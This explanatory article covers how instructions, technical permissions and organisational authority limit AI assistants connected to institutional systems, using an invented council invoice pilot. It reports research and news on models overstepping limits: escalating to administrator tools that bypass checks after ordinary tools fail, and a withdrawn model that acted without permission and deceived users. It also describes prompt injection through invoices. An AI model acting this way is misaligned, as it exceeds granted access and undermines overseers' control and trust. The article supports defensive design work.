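# Instructions, technical permissions and organisational authority for AI assistants connected to institutional systems

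## How an assistant acts inside an institution, and the three limits on it

An AI assistant is an AI model that can act on other systems through tools. A chatbot without tools only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. When an institution connects the model to its email, files or finance software, the model's output can directly send a message or change a record. Three limits apply to what the assistant does. Instructions state what the model should and should not do. Technical permissions determine which actions the connected systems will carry out for the assistant's account. Organisational authority, which comes from law or the institution's own rules, determines who may make decisions that bind the institution. Different people set these limits and record them in different places, so the limits can conflict.

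In this invented example, a city council is piloting an assistant that helps process suppliers' invoices for its works department, which maintains roads and public buildings.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose an officer in the works department asks the assistant to prepare the payment for last week's delivery of road salt. The host software, the program in which the assistant runs, passes this request to the model along with the council's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The list gives each tool's name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model has no direct connection to the finance system, so it can only write out, in a fixed format, the name of a tool and the inputs for it. In this case, it names the tool that fetches invoices and gives the salt invoice's number as the input. This is a tool call, a request from the model that makes another system read, write,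 send or change something.

The host software sends the call to the finance system with a credential, which is the key, token or password that proves which account the assistant is using. The finance system checks the credential and the request, then carries out the request or refuses it. The reply goes back to the model, which may then propose another call. The salt payment might take three calls: one to read the invoice, one to read the purchase order that the invoice should match, and one to draft the payment.

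Reading data counts as acting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on access control for such systems, defines a tool call broadly enough to include low-risk reads as well as high-consequence writes. One reason to include reads is that the model uses whatever the assistant has read to work out its next step. An invoice, for example, may contain words that the model takes as an instruction, a problem security researchers call prompt injection.

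Surapani and colleagues also observe that the user who requested the task, the component that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be distinct. In the salt example, these are the works officer, the model, the host software and the finance system. The officer never contacts the finance system, which often can check only the credential. If the model misreads the request and asks for the wrong invoice, the finance system still receives a properly formed call.

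Many developers build this path with the Model Context Protocol, a public standard that the AI company Anthropic created for connecting AI models to other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits, a figure that measures developers' activity and only loosely reflects working deployments. In the protocol's terms, the host software contains a client, and a server in front of the institution's system offers that system's functions as tools. The client requests the list of tools, the model selects one, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result or an error. The server may also offer a shorter list to a caller with fewer rights, so that the model never receives the omitted tools.

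Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on this exchange, classes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself, based on the context and the user's prompts. Specifications of this kind use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under this one, servers must validate their inputs and implement access controls. A human should be able to deny a tool call, and the client should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. A developer could therefore leave out the confirmation step without breaking a strict requirement, so the council has to find out whether the works officer will be asked to confirm before the assistant drafts the salt payment. The requirement for access controls also doesn't prove that the product the council bought has working ones.

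Under the same specification, clients should pass certain errors from a failed call back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. These include incorrectly formatted dates and failures in the system behind the server. After an error, the model may propose the same action with different inputs, or a different tool.

### Authentication and authorisation

When the call reaches its target, the receiving system makes two checks. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. For the salt invoice, the finance system first identifies the account by confirming that the credential is genuine and in date. It then looks up whether that account may read works invoices. An account can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, a member of the library staff has a valid login to the council's network but no right to open the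 finance ledger.

The protocol uses different response codes for failed authentication and insufficient permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client that connects over the web to send its access token, a form of credential, with every request. The server returns 401 if the token is invalid or expired, and 403 if the token is valid but the permissions are insufficient. The web standards name 403 "Forbidden" and 401 "Unauthorized", which can mislead newcomers because 401 usually signals a failure of authentication.

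One server may issue a token and another may check it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts the protocol, compares the server that issues tokens to a passport office and the server that receives the call to a bouncer. The issuing server establishes who the caller is and what it has been granted, but the receiving server still decides whether the token is valid there and whether local policy allows the particular call.

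A request may have to pass more than one access check. The protocol forbids a server to pass on tokens meant for something else, so a server that connects the assistant to the council's finance system needs a separate credential for that system. The finance system then applies the rights of the account behind that second credential, regardless of which officer began the conversation.

Two further details of the Model Context Protocol rules limit what an institution can infer from using the standard. First, the token scheme is optional, and a developer who leaves it out has to provide the required access controls some other way. Second, a client that receives a 403 refusal may still be able to get access. The server's reply may name the missing permission, and the client may then request a new token that includes it. A client acting for a user should make this request, while one acting on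 its own behalf may make it or give up. Whoever controls the issuing of tokens then decides whether the refusal stands.

These controls determine whether an action is authorised without relying on the model's judgement. AG-UI's *Tool calls*, working documentation for a protocol between assistants and the applications that host them, describes the division of labour as "the agent proposes, the application disposes". Surapani and colleagues similarly treat a model's output as something for the authorisation check to examine, never as the check itself. The model's judgement that a payment is proper is therefore no reason for the finance system to accept it.

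### The three limits

An **instruction** is text that someone gives the model to tell it what it should or should not do. The staff who set up the assistant write standing instructions in its configuration, and users add their own with each request, which are kept in the record of the conversation. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules, and lists hard constraints as a separate measure. The separation makes sense because, if the model proposes a call that its instructions forbid, the call has the same form as any other, and the target system will carry it out if the account has the right. The council then learns of the breach from a log or from its consequences.

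A **technical permission** is a right to perform a certain action on a certain object. An administrator grants it in a system's settings, and software outside the model enforces it. "Read works invoices" is one such permission, and "read invoices" is a wider one. The finance system's administrator sets the permissions for that system, and the email system's administrator sets those for email. The settings themselves are the record of what has been granted. At an enforcement point, software allows or refuses a tool call according to a rule. If the rule works, an assistant that tries to read an invoice outside its permission is refused, and the invoice stays unread. The Agentic AI Foundation advises institutions to enforce such limits somewhere they control rather than rely on the assistant to behave well. A permission that is set too wide produces no refusal, so there is no sign that anything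 is wrong.

**Organisational authority** is the power, conferred by law or an institution's rules, to make decisions that bind the institution. In a council, it starts with legislation and the elected members, who delegate parts of it to named posts. Documents such as the council's constitution, scheme of delegation and financial regulations record who holds it. People with authority can use it to give an approval, which is a recorded decision, by someone entitled to make it, that a specified action may go ahead. If someone acts without authority, the software may not detect it and a payment may still go out. The council may then have to recover the money, and an auditor may report the payment. Whether the council is bound depends on the law and the council's own rules.

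The word "authorised" is used for both technical permission and organisational authority, which makes the two easy to confuse. An administrator can tick a box to authorise an account to release payments. This gives the account a technical permission, but does not give anyone the authority to decide that the council owes a supplier money. It is just as common for a head of finance to have full authority over a payment but no login to the payment system.

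Software standards do not yet neatly connect an access token to the human decision that is supposed to lie behind it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes open questions for public comment on how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action and how to handle delegation when it acts on somebody's behalf. The consultation closed in April 2026. The paper lists several existing standards for issuing and checking tokens, so the questions concern the connection between the token and the decision.

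Surapani and colleagues draw that connection by arranging the parties in layers, with the human user at the top as the source of legitimate authority and the organisation that runs the assistant beneath. In their scheme, every later action should trace back to something the user delegated. That requirement suits a council well, but the order of the layers suits it less well, because a works officer's only authority over public money is what the council has given to the post. The chain of authority therefore has to run from the council's rules to the officer, and then to the assistant.

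The Australian Signals Directorate guidance says organisations should define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. The people who design or operate the system should decide when an action needs human approval, and the guidance expressly says the assistant should not make that decision. An assistant that chose which payments were important enough for a human to see would be setting the limits of its own discretion.

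### The council's plan and the account it used

Before the pilot began, the council wrote a planning document, a statement of what the assistant may and may not do. It has six lines:

- **P1.** The assistant reads invoices and purchase orders of the works department only.
- **P2.** It drafts payments but never releases them.
- **P3.** Payments over £10,000 need two budget officers, neither of whom requested the payment.
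- **P4.** It has no access to payroll.
- **P5.** It emails council addresses only.
- **P6.** Its access ends with the pilot.

Drafting a payment means entering the payee, the amount and the reference for someone to check, while releasing it means sending the money. The finance system does not read the planning document, so each line of that document takes effect only through a sentence in the model's instructions, a setting in a system or a rule that officers follow.

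The assistant also needed an account. A new one would have required somebody to work out and configure its rights, so to save time the council ran the pilot on an existing finance service account. A service account is an account that belongs to a piece of software and not to a person. The shortcut has a counterpart in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, in a scenario where an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract records "to reduce friction". An account taken over in this way may carry excess access, meaning rights that the assistant holds and its task does not need. The council's account has ten rights:

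1. Read works invoices.
2. Read other departments' invoices.
3. Read works purchase orders.
4. Read other departments' purchase orders.
5. Draft payments.
6. Release payments.
7. Edit suppliers' bank details.
8. Read payroll.
9. Send email inside the council.
10. Send email outside the council.

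## What a written instruction can and cannot do

The council wrote line P2 of its plan into the model's standing instructions as "Draft payments, but never release them." The borrowed finance account can release payments, so unless somebody changes the account, only that sentence keeps the assistant from sending money. How much protection it gives depends on how a model comes to follow written instructions.

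### How an instruction takes effect

The host software passes the model one long text containing everything from the standing instructions to the results of earlier tool calls, with markers showing where each part came from. The model generates its next words from the whole text. The sentence about releasing payments has an effect because the developer trained the model to follow instructions like it. No program checks the proposed call against that sentence.

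Developers also train models to rank conflicting instructions in what they call an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the order that OpenAI uses. The system message, which comes from the company that provides the model, ranks highest, followed by the application developer's message, the user's message and the text that tools return. The council's standing instructions would sit at the system or developer level, the works officer's request at the user level and the text of an invoice at the tool level.

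Guo and colleagues give an exact rule for the ranking. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Take the roles from highest to lowest, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that role i's instructions allow. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response lies in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

If the officer asks for a shorter payment reference, the model can comply without releasing any payment, so it should follow the request. If the officer asks it to release the salt payment, the model cannot satisfy both the officer and the council, so it should ignore the request. The rule settles conflicts, but it gives no protection where the higher-level instructions do not cover a case. An instruction in an invoice to treat it as urgent does not contradict the council's instructions, so on a literal reading the model may act on it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) starts from a stricter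 premise, that text from a tool may supply information but not new instructions.

Guo and colleagues trained a model to rank its instructions by having a second model write low-priority messages designed to make the first break a high-priority rule. The second model revised each attempt based on whether it had worked. A short program graded the first model's answers, and training reinforced the ones that kept the rule. The tasks were easy, so a failure usually meant that the model had ranked its instructions wrongly. Some tasks counted a refusal as a failure, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. Across 16 tests, the average share of responses that kept the higher-ranked rule rose from 84.1% to 94.1% for GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. When people adapted their attacks to the model, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. After training, the model's ordinary chat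 answers won somewhat fewer comparisons against those of an older model.

According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), developers fix the role labels during training, models learn this ranking for fewer than five levels, and it remains unclear whether they can handle more. A council has more ranks than that. Messages from the head of finance and the works officer both carry the user label, so the model can't tell from the labels whose instructions rank higher.

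Models also differ in whether they learn the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a test of eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions, mostly about format and style. Some models tended to follow the system instructions, some tended to follow the user's, and for others the rank made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, usually followed the user, although the researchers could tell from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By adjusting that activity, they raised its compliance with the system instructions from 13.2% to 53.0%. They tested the adjustment on only one model and four conflicts, so it is slight evidence about models in general. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the ranking a core means of keeping such systems controllable, but says it has proved brittle in recent evaluations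 of commercial models.

### Why prompt injection is possible

Prompt injection is possible because the model receives its instructions and its data in the same text. A finance system accepts a number in the amount field and will not act on a sentence typed there. A model reads an invoice as language, and a sentence in the invoice can have the same form as an instruction. Markers show that the sentence came from a tool, but whether the model gives it less weight depends on the model's training.

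If developers stopped models from acting on anything they retrieve, the assistant would lose much of its usefulness. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a tool's documentation is itself outside text that has to change what the model does. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a reported software fault, and the assistant finds that the fault depends on another one and summarises both. The paper distinguishes a helpful adjustment from an injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. If a delivery note says that half the salt will arrive next week, the assistant should look for a second note. A request in the same note to change the supplier's bank details would go far beyond what the officer asked for.

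Web browsers face a similar problem, since almost every page loads code that strangers wrote. Browser makers restrict which code may load and what that code may read. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that current assistants have neither safeguard. The source of an instruction is hard to establish once it is in the text, and the instruction hierarchy confines the instruction only with some probability.

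The damage depends on what else the assistant can do. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body. They warn against giving one assistant access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The council's assistant has all three, because its account can read payroll, it reads invoices written by suppliers, and it can send email outside the council.

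### Why an instruction is not an access control

Rittenhouse and Johnson conclude that "the model is never the control." The argument has three premises: a model tends to follow instructions but may not, the text that limits it competes with other text in its input, and the model must apply the limit to itself. A council officer might reply that recent models almost always comply. That reply has some force, but it affects each premise differently.

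A written instruction makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding text. A control that correctly refuses 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can look for those failures. McCauley and colleagues, who work at the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations five times each on 2,323 scenarios in which instructions conflict. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so a council with one of the best models can expect it to keep most rules most of the time. But the 97.8% was measured on a particular set of scenarios, and even there the model failed about once in 45 times. The seriousness of that failure rate depends on how often the assistant acts.

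Hierarchy training has helped most with conflicts between texts. Guo and colleagues report that their trained model reached the ceiling of an internal test of prompt injection. That test used fixed attacks, so the model's 88.2% score against people who adapted their attacks better indicates how it would perform against a determined opponent. McCauley and colleagues found that models that did well against users did not always do well against tools. On average, models kept to system rules in 84.6% of cases when a user contradicted them, but kept to the user's task in only 69.6% of cases when text from a tool contradicted it.

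When users pushed against the rules, models complied least with restrictions on which tools they could call, such as the council's "never release payments". When the contrary text came from a tool, several models resisted unauthorised actions better than they resisted changes to the language or facts of their answers. With such a model, a hostile invoice is more likely to distort the assistant's summary than to trigger a payment, but an officer may then approve the payment based on that summary. Stricter wording of the rules helped some models and not others.

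However often the model complies with an instruction, it is still applying its own limit. If the finance system blocks the model from releasing payments, a wrong payment requires two faults, because the model must propose it and the system must let it through. With only an instruction in place, one misreading can lead the model both to propose the wrong payment and to miss the error. Councils trust clerks to apply their own instructions too, but for the same reason they do not usually let one clerk both enter and release a large payment. A second model that checks the first one's proposals would separate the two jobs, but it would also be right only most of the time.

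### What a small failure rate adds up to

Suppose the assistant takes 200 actions a day, each with a 99.5% chance of complying with its instructions, and suppose the actions are independent, so that one outcome has no influence on another. The chance that all 200 comply is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.367. The chance of at least one breach is therefore 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, about 63% a day. The same calculation for other rates gives:

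| Compliance per action | Average breaches a day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 87% | almost 100% |
| 99.5% | 1 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% | almost 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 2% | 99% |
| 99.999% | 0.002 | 0.2% | 39% |

To keep the yearly chance of a breach down to 1%, the assistant could break a rule in no more than about one in five million actions. A benchmark of a few thousand scenarios cannot establish a rate that low. These figures do not measure harm, since a breach may be as trivial as a payment reference in the wrong format. They also assume that every action gives the model an opportunity to break a rule.

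If the actions are not independent, the average is still one breach a day, because averages add up whether or not events are linked. The chance of a day with any breach does change. Suppose the actions fall into ten batches of 20, and each batch complies or fails as a whole. The chance drops from 63% to about 5%, but any day with a breach has at least 20. If all 200 actions comply or fail together, an average of 199 days in 200 have no breaches and the other has 200. Such links are likely in practice. For example, one supplier may send 20 invoices from the same template, and an unusual line in the template then reaches the model 20 times. The council would see long periods without breaches and could easily mistake them for proof that the instruction works.

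The 99.5% rate may change with conditions. A rate measured on ordinary invoices does not apply to an invoice written to mislead the model, and it may not apply when the finance system keeps returning errors.

### ToolPrivBench

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how errors affect AI models' behaviour. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including business, government and healthcare. In each scenario, the model gets a task and six tools, three with ordinary rights and three with wider ones, such as administrator access or the ability to skip validation. Any one of the six can complete the task alone, so the model never needs the wider rights. Two AI models checked this for every scenario, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful scenarios.

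The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error unrelated to rights, such as a lost connection. A second call to the same tool succeeds, and the tools with wider rights work at once. The model has five turns. The researchers count a case as over-privileged if the model uses a tool with wider rights while it still has an ordinary one that it has not tried. In one run, a small model had to enrol a student on a course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error message saying that the service was momentarily unreachable, with an instruction to retry. The model instead used an administrative tool that bypasses the enrolment checks.

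Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models most often picked tools that carried administrator authority or skipped safety checks, and least often picked tools that acted on more people or records than the task required. The standard prompt contained no instruction about rights, so these figures describe how the models behave without one.

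Tool failures had a strong effect even on a careful model. GPT-5.2 started with a tool with wider rights in 5 scenarios, turned to one after one ordinary tool had failed in 13, and did so after two had failed in 35. These 53 scenarios make up its 9.7%. Fewer runs can reach the later stages, so the rate of escalation at each stage rose at least as steeply as the counts. This is direct evidence against treating actions as independent, because a single outage in the finance system would affect every invoice in the queue.

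Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first, existing safety training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests, cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5% but its over-privileged choices only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In another model, harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7% while over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Recognising a harmful request is evidently a different skill from choosing the narrower of two permitted tools. The second remedy was a prompt that told the model to prefer the fewest rights and to retry at the same level before going higher. It helped, but less after ordinary tools had failed. The third, training aimed directly at over-privileged choices, did better and reduced them to 27.0% in Qwen3-8B. The three models that received this training kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores for general knowledge, mathematics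 and tool choice.

ToolPrivBench is a simulation, so its errors are scripted and no real records change. Real systems seldom offer six tools that can each do the whole task, and real work may take far more than five turns. Every ordinary tool in the benchmark also fails once, so the results show how models behave when tools fail. These choices let the researchers attribute unnecessary use of broad permissions to the model, but the percentages don't predict how often the council's assistant would release a payment.

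### Adding labels to the tools

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose better when told which tools carry the most power. They ran the 544 scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. An AI model drafted the labels without seeing which tools the benchmark counted as ordinary. An independent person labelled a sample of the tools and chose the same class for 82% of them.

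The researchers compared a plain prompt, Yang and colleagues' least-privilege instruction, the labels, and the instruction combined with the labels. In a fifth condition, they added irrelevant notes about response times to check whether any extra text would have the same effect. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the model made an over-privileged choice, followed by the percentage it completed without ever using a tool with wider rights.

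| Model | Over-privileged: plain prompt | Instruction | Labels | Both | Completed safely: plain prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 29.8 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 21.3 | 48.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
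| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 9.9 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

The labels reduced over-privileged choices in every model that made such choices at a measurable rate. The irrelevant notes did not reduce them in any model, and DeepSeek-v3.2's rate rose by 12.1 points, so text with no bearing on rights can still change which tool a model picks.

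Much of the improvement from labels alone came from models delaying escalation. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B with a plain prompt tried one ordinary tool, got an error and escalated. With labels, it escalated only after all three ordinary tools had returned errors, and the benchmark does not count escalation at that point as over-privileged. With both labels and the instruction, which recommends a retry at the same level, it retried the first tool and succeeded. With labels alone, DeepSeek-v3.2 used tools with wider rights at some point in 71.3% of scenarios, up from 62.9% without them.

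GPT-5.2's score of zero on 544 scenarios has a statistical margin of up to about 1%, so its true failure rate could still be half a percent, the rate that gives the council's 63%. The score also leaves out late escalation, and GPT-5.2 used a tool with wider rights at some point in 2.4% of scenarios.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios with the plain prompt, mainly because it tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the failure. That would be tolerable for the salt payment, since the officer could try again later. Part of Llama-3.1-8B's improvement came from failing to finish scenarios, because it often called tools that did not exist.

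The study also ran two of the smaller models without scripted errors. Qwen3-8B used a tool with wider rights in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%, so most of their over-privileged choices were reactions to failure. Results also vary with the set-up. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while this study measured 12.9%. The study ran each condition once, and its labels separated ordinary from wider rights perfectly, which an institution's own labels may not. When the researchers replaced 30% of the label values with random numbers, most of the effect remained. A model will therefore follow wrong labels too, and anyone who can edit a tool's description can influence which tool the model chooses. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an addition to enforcement outside the model that takes little effort.

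### Training a model to use fewer rights

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 practice tasks in a working test environment. They defined how much access each task reasonably required, and software scored every action on six scales, including changes to data, contact with outside systems, access to secrets and breadth of effect. The reward fell when the model exceeded the task's allowance on any scale, even if the environment blocked the attempt.

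After training, the share of runs that finished correctly and within the allowance on 500 new tasks rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The untrained model had received the same written instruction to use the fewest rights, so much of the improvement came from applying that instruction better. The 98.48% is from the best of three training runs, and the other two reached about 86% on a smaller test.

The training made almost no difference on ToolPrivBench with its standard prompt, where the trained model made over-privileged choices in 45.0% of scenarios and the untrained model in 45.2%. After 400 more practice tasks, half of them in the style of that benchmark, the trained model's rate fell to 38.1%, and to 26.7% when it was also given a least-privilege instruction. The council therefore has little reason to rely on a supplier's claim that it has trained its model to respect limits until somebody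 tests the model on the council's own tools. Tu and Tu state that the training does not guarantee enforcement and should supplement permission checks.

According to a summary of the FORTIS benchmark, ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often used more access than their tasks needed. Errors increased when requests were incomplete or stressed convenience, which is common in requests from busy officers.

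### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

The newest evidence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September it would not release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays the Wall Street Journal's original report that the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use external tools when that could be unsafe.

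OpenAI based its decision on several faults, including more deception than in the previous model. The reports give no failure rates, so the tables above cannot include GPT-6.1 Astra. The case is still evidence against assuming that each new model will keep to its limits better than the one before. The model had improved at finishing tasks where earlier ones stopped short. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain said it remains difficult to balance staying in scope against pushing through obstacles. In ToolPrivBench, models face the same tension when an ordinary tool fails and a more powerful one would finish the job.

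### What instructions do well

An access rule can specify an account, an action, an object and perhaps an amount, but not the purpose of the work. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to post a comment on a reported fault and then to summarise it. Only the first request needs write permission, but nobody knows which permissions are necessary until the user makes the request. An administrator who sets permissions in advance therefore has to allow for both, and the user's request then indicates which permissions the model should use.

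Written instructions can guide most of the judgement in the council's work, which technical permissions cannot do. If the salt invoice is £40 higher than the purchase order, the finance system can check whether the account may read both documents, but permissions cannot establish whether the difference is a fuel surcharge or a typing error. A written instruction can direct the model to compare the two documents, explain the difference to the officer and ask before it drafts anything. Instructions can also set the tone of an email to a supplier whose payment is late, or specify plain language for a summary. An occasional lapse in these matters does little harm, and somebody will usually notice it.

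Instructions about when the model should ask work best in addition to the approvals the council requires in every case. If the model fails to flag an odd invoice, the officer loses a useful warning, but a payment over £10,000 should still need approval from two budget officers. Where a limit must hold every time, the council needs a control outside the model. For confidential records, that can mean filtering the data before it reaches the model.

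An instruction is still useful after an administrator has removed the right to release payments, because without one the model may treat the finance system's refusal as an obstacle and look for another tool. In the tests by Parkinson and colleagues, the least-privilege instruction increased the share of scenarios completed without wider rights in seven of the eight models. The council could keep its sentence about drafting and add that the assistant should stop after a refusal and tell the works officer what it was trying to do.

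## What a technical permission can and cannot do

Unlike an instruction, a technical permission does not depend on the model's compliance. But the software behind it enforces only the rules administrators have configured, and only on the calls that reach it.

### The parts of a permission

A permission is a rule about an account, an action, an object and any conditions. Lines P1 and P6 of the council's plan could together become this rule: the assistant's account (account) may read (action) an invoice (object) if the invoice belongs to the works department and the pilot has not ended (conditions). If any part is missing, the rule allows more than the plan does. Without the conditions, the assistant could read every department's invoices indefinitely.

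Saltzer and Schroeder's paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* uses "principal" for the entity that holds permissions, and treats it as the unit of accountability. If another program still uses the finance service account that the council gave its assistant, the finance system treats both programs as one principal and cannot distinguish their requests.

A system also needs a rule for requests that no permission mentions. Under default-deny, it refuses them. If it allowed them instead, the council would have to think of every harmful action in advance, and the assistant could use any new function in the finance system as soon as it was added.

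Administrators seldom write a separate rule for each account and object. They usually work with roles, attributes or token scopes.

A **role** is a named bundle of permissions. The council could create a "works invoice clerk" role with permission to read works invoices and purchase orders and to draft payments, then assign it to the assistant and two junior clerks. Roles are easy to review, but if an administrator later adds a permission to the role for the clerks, the assistant receives it too.

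An **attribute** is a fact about the account, the object, the action or the circumstances. The finance system might allow access to an invoice only if the department recorded on it matches the department recorded for the account. If a clerk recodes the salt invoice from works to parks, the assistant loses access to it even though nobody has edited a permission. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the department field, and anyone who can edit that field can change who can read the invoice.

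A **token scope** is a label on an access token, such as "invoices.read", that limits what the holder can do with it. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary scopes do not express a task's purpose, which documents it concerns or when it ends. "Invoices.read" does not express P1 because it doesn't distinguish works invoices from other invoices. The council could use the scope to let the assistant call the invoice tool and an attribute rule to limit which invoices it gets.

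### Checking every access, each time

Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check every access to every object. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a university course page, calls it the core of access control today.

A check made only at start-up can become outdated because the facts it relied on can change. Suppose the host software confirms at nine o'clock that an officer belongs to the works department, then leaves the session open all day. At eleven the officer transfers to the library service. Without another check, the assistant continues to fetch works invoices for a member of the library staff until the session closes. The object can also change during a session, such as when a clerk recodes an invoice, and so can the circumstances, such as when the pilot ends.

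An access token can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If the receiving system relies only on the information in the token, a token that lasts an hour can keep an outdated decision in force for up to an hour. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay. A fresh look-up for each request removes most of it, but work then stops when the look-up service is down.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, applies the principle to assistants. Permission for one action does not extend to the next. The software must fix the complete request, including the recipient and any inputs that affect its reach, before checking it, and then execute exactly that version. Otherwise the finance system could check a £4,200 payment to the salt supplier and then send a different amount.

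An approval can also become outdated. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an article by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, describes a hypothetical employee who asks an assistant for access to a customer's dashboard. After the approver agrees, the system rechecks that she works with that customer and that the approver has authority over the dashboard. If she has moved to other work since asking, the request goes to review.

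### Where to enforce a rule

The council could enforce P1 in the invoice tool's code, in a gateway that the assistant's calls pass through, in the layer that retrieves data for the model, or in the finance system itself. Each location covers different calls.

| Place | Calls it can check | How a request can reach the data without it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own code | Calls to that tool, with all their inputs | Another tool or script with a credential for the same system |
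| A gateway between the assistant and the systems | Every call routed through it, with the tool's name and inputs | Tools built into the host software, or a direct network connection |
| The data-retrieval layer | Searches and reads, along with the records they would return | A tool that queries the system directly, or a user who pastes the text in |
| The target system | Every request for its own records, from any program | Copies elsewhere, such as exports, search indexes and old emails |

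A check in the tool's code can use detailed knowledge of the task, but the council would have to repeat it in every tool that handles invoices. A gateway keeps the rules in one place. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson consider default-deny on individual tool calls the most critical pattern for securing assistants. They name Cedar and Open Policy Agent, two programs that evaluate access rules, as ways to do this at scale.

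A gateway protects nothing if the assistant can bypass it. Silverlock therefore pairs checks on tool calls with limits on network connections. Network controls can usually identify a connection's destination, but often cannot distinguish reading an invoice from changing one. Checks on tool calls can, but they do not cover a program that opens its own connection. If the two work independently, a fault in one leaves the other in place.

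Useful rules are harder to write for assistants that work through a screen and a mouse. If opening an invoice and releasing a payment are both button clicks, a rule about clicks cannot distinguish them. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that checking only the final tool calls can leave gaps. They describe a system called ceLLMate that instead applies rules to the web requests produced by a browser assistant's clicks. Those requests show which operation the assistant is asking the website to perform.

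Access checks in the target system, here the finance system, give the widest coverage of its records because they apply to requests from the assistant, the clerks' screens and any forgotten script. However, if every request arrives from the same service account, the system cannot distinguish between officers or apply different rules to them.

### Filtering data before it reaches the model

In September 2026, Rittenhouse and Johnson advised organisations to apply the user's own permissions when an assistant retrieves data, using the role or attribute rules they already have, and to remove anything the user is not allowed to see before the results reach the model. Under their test, an assistant should get a record only if the user it is working for could get it through the application's normal screens.

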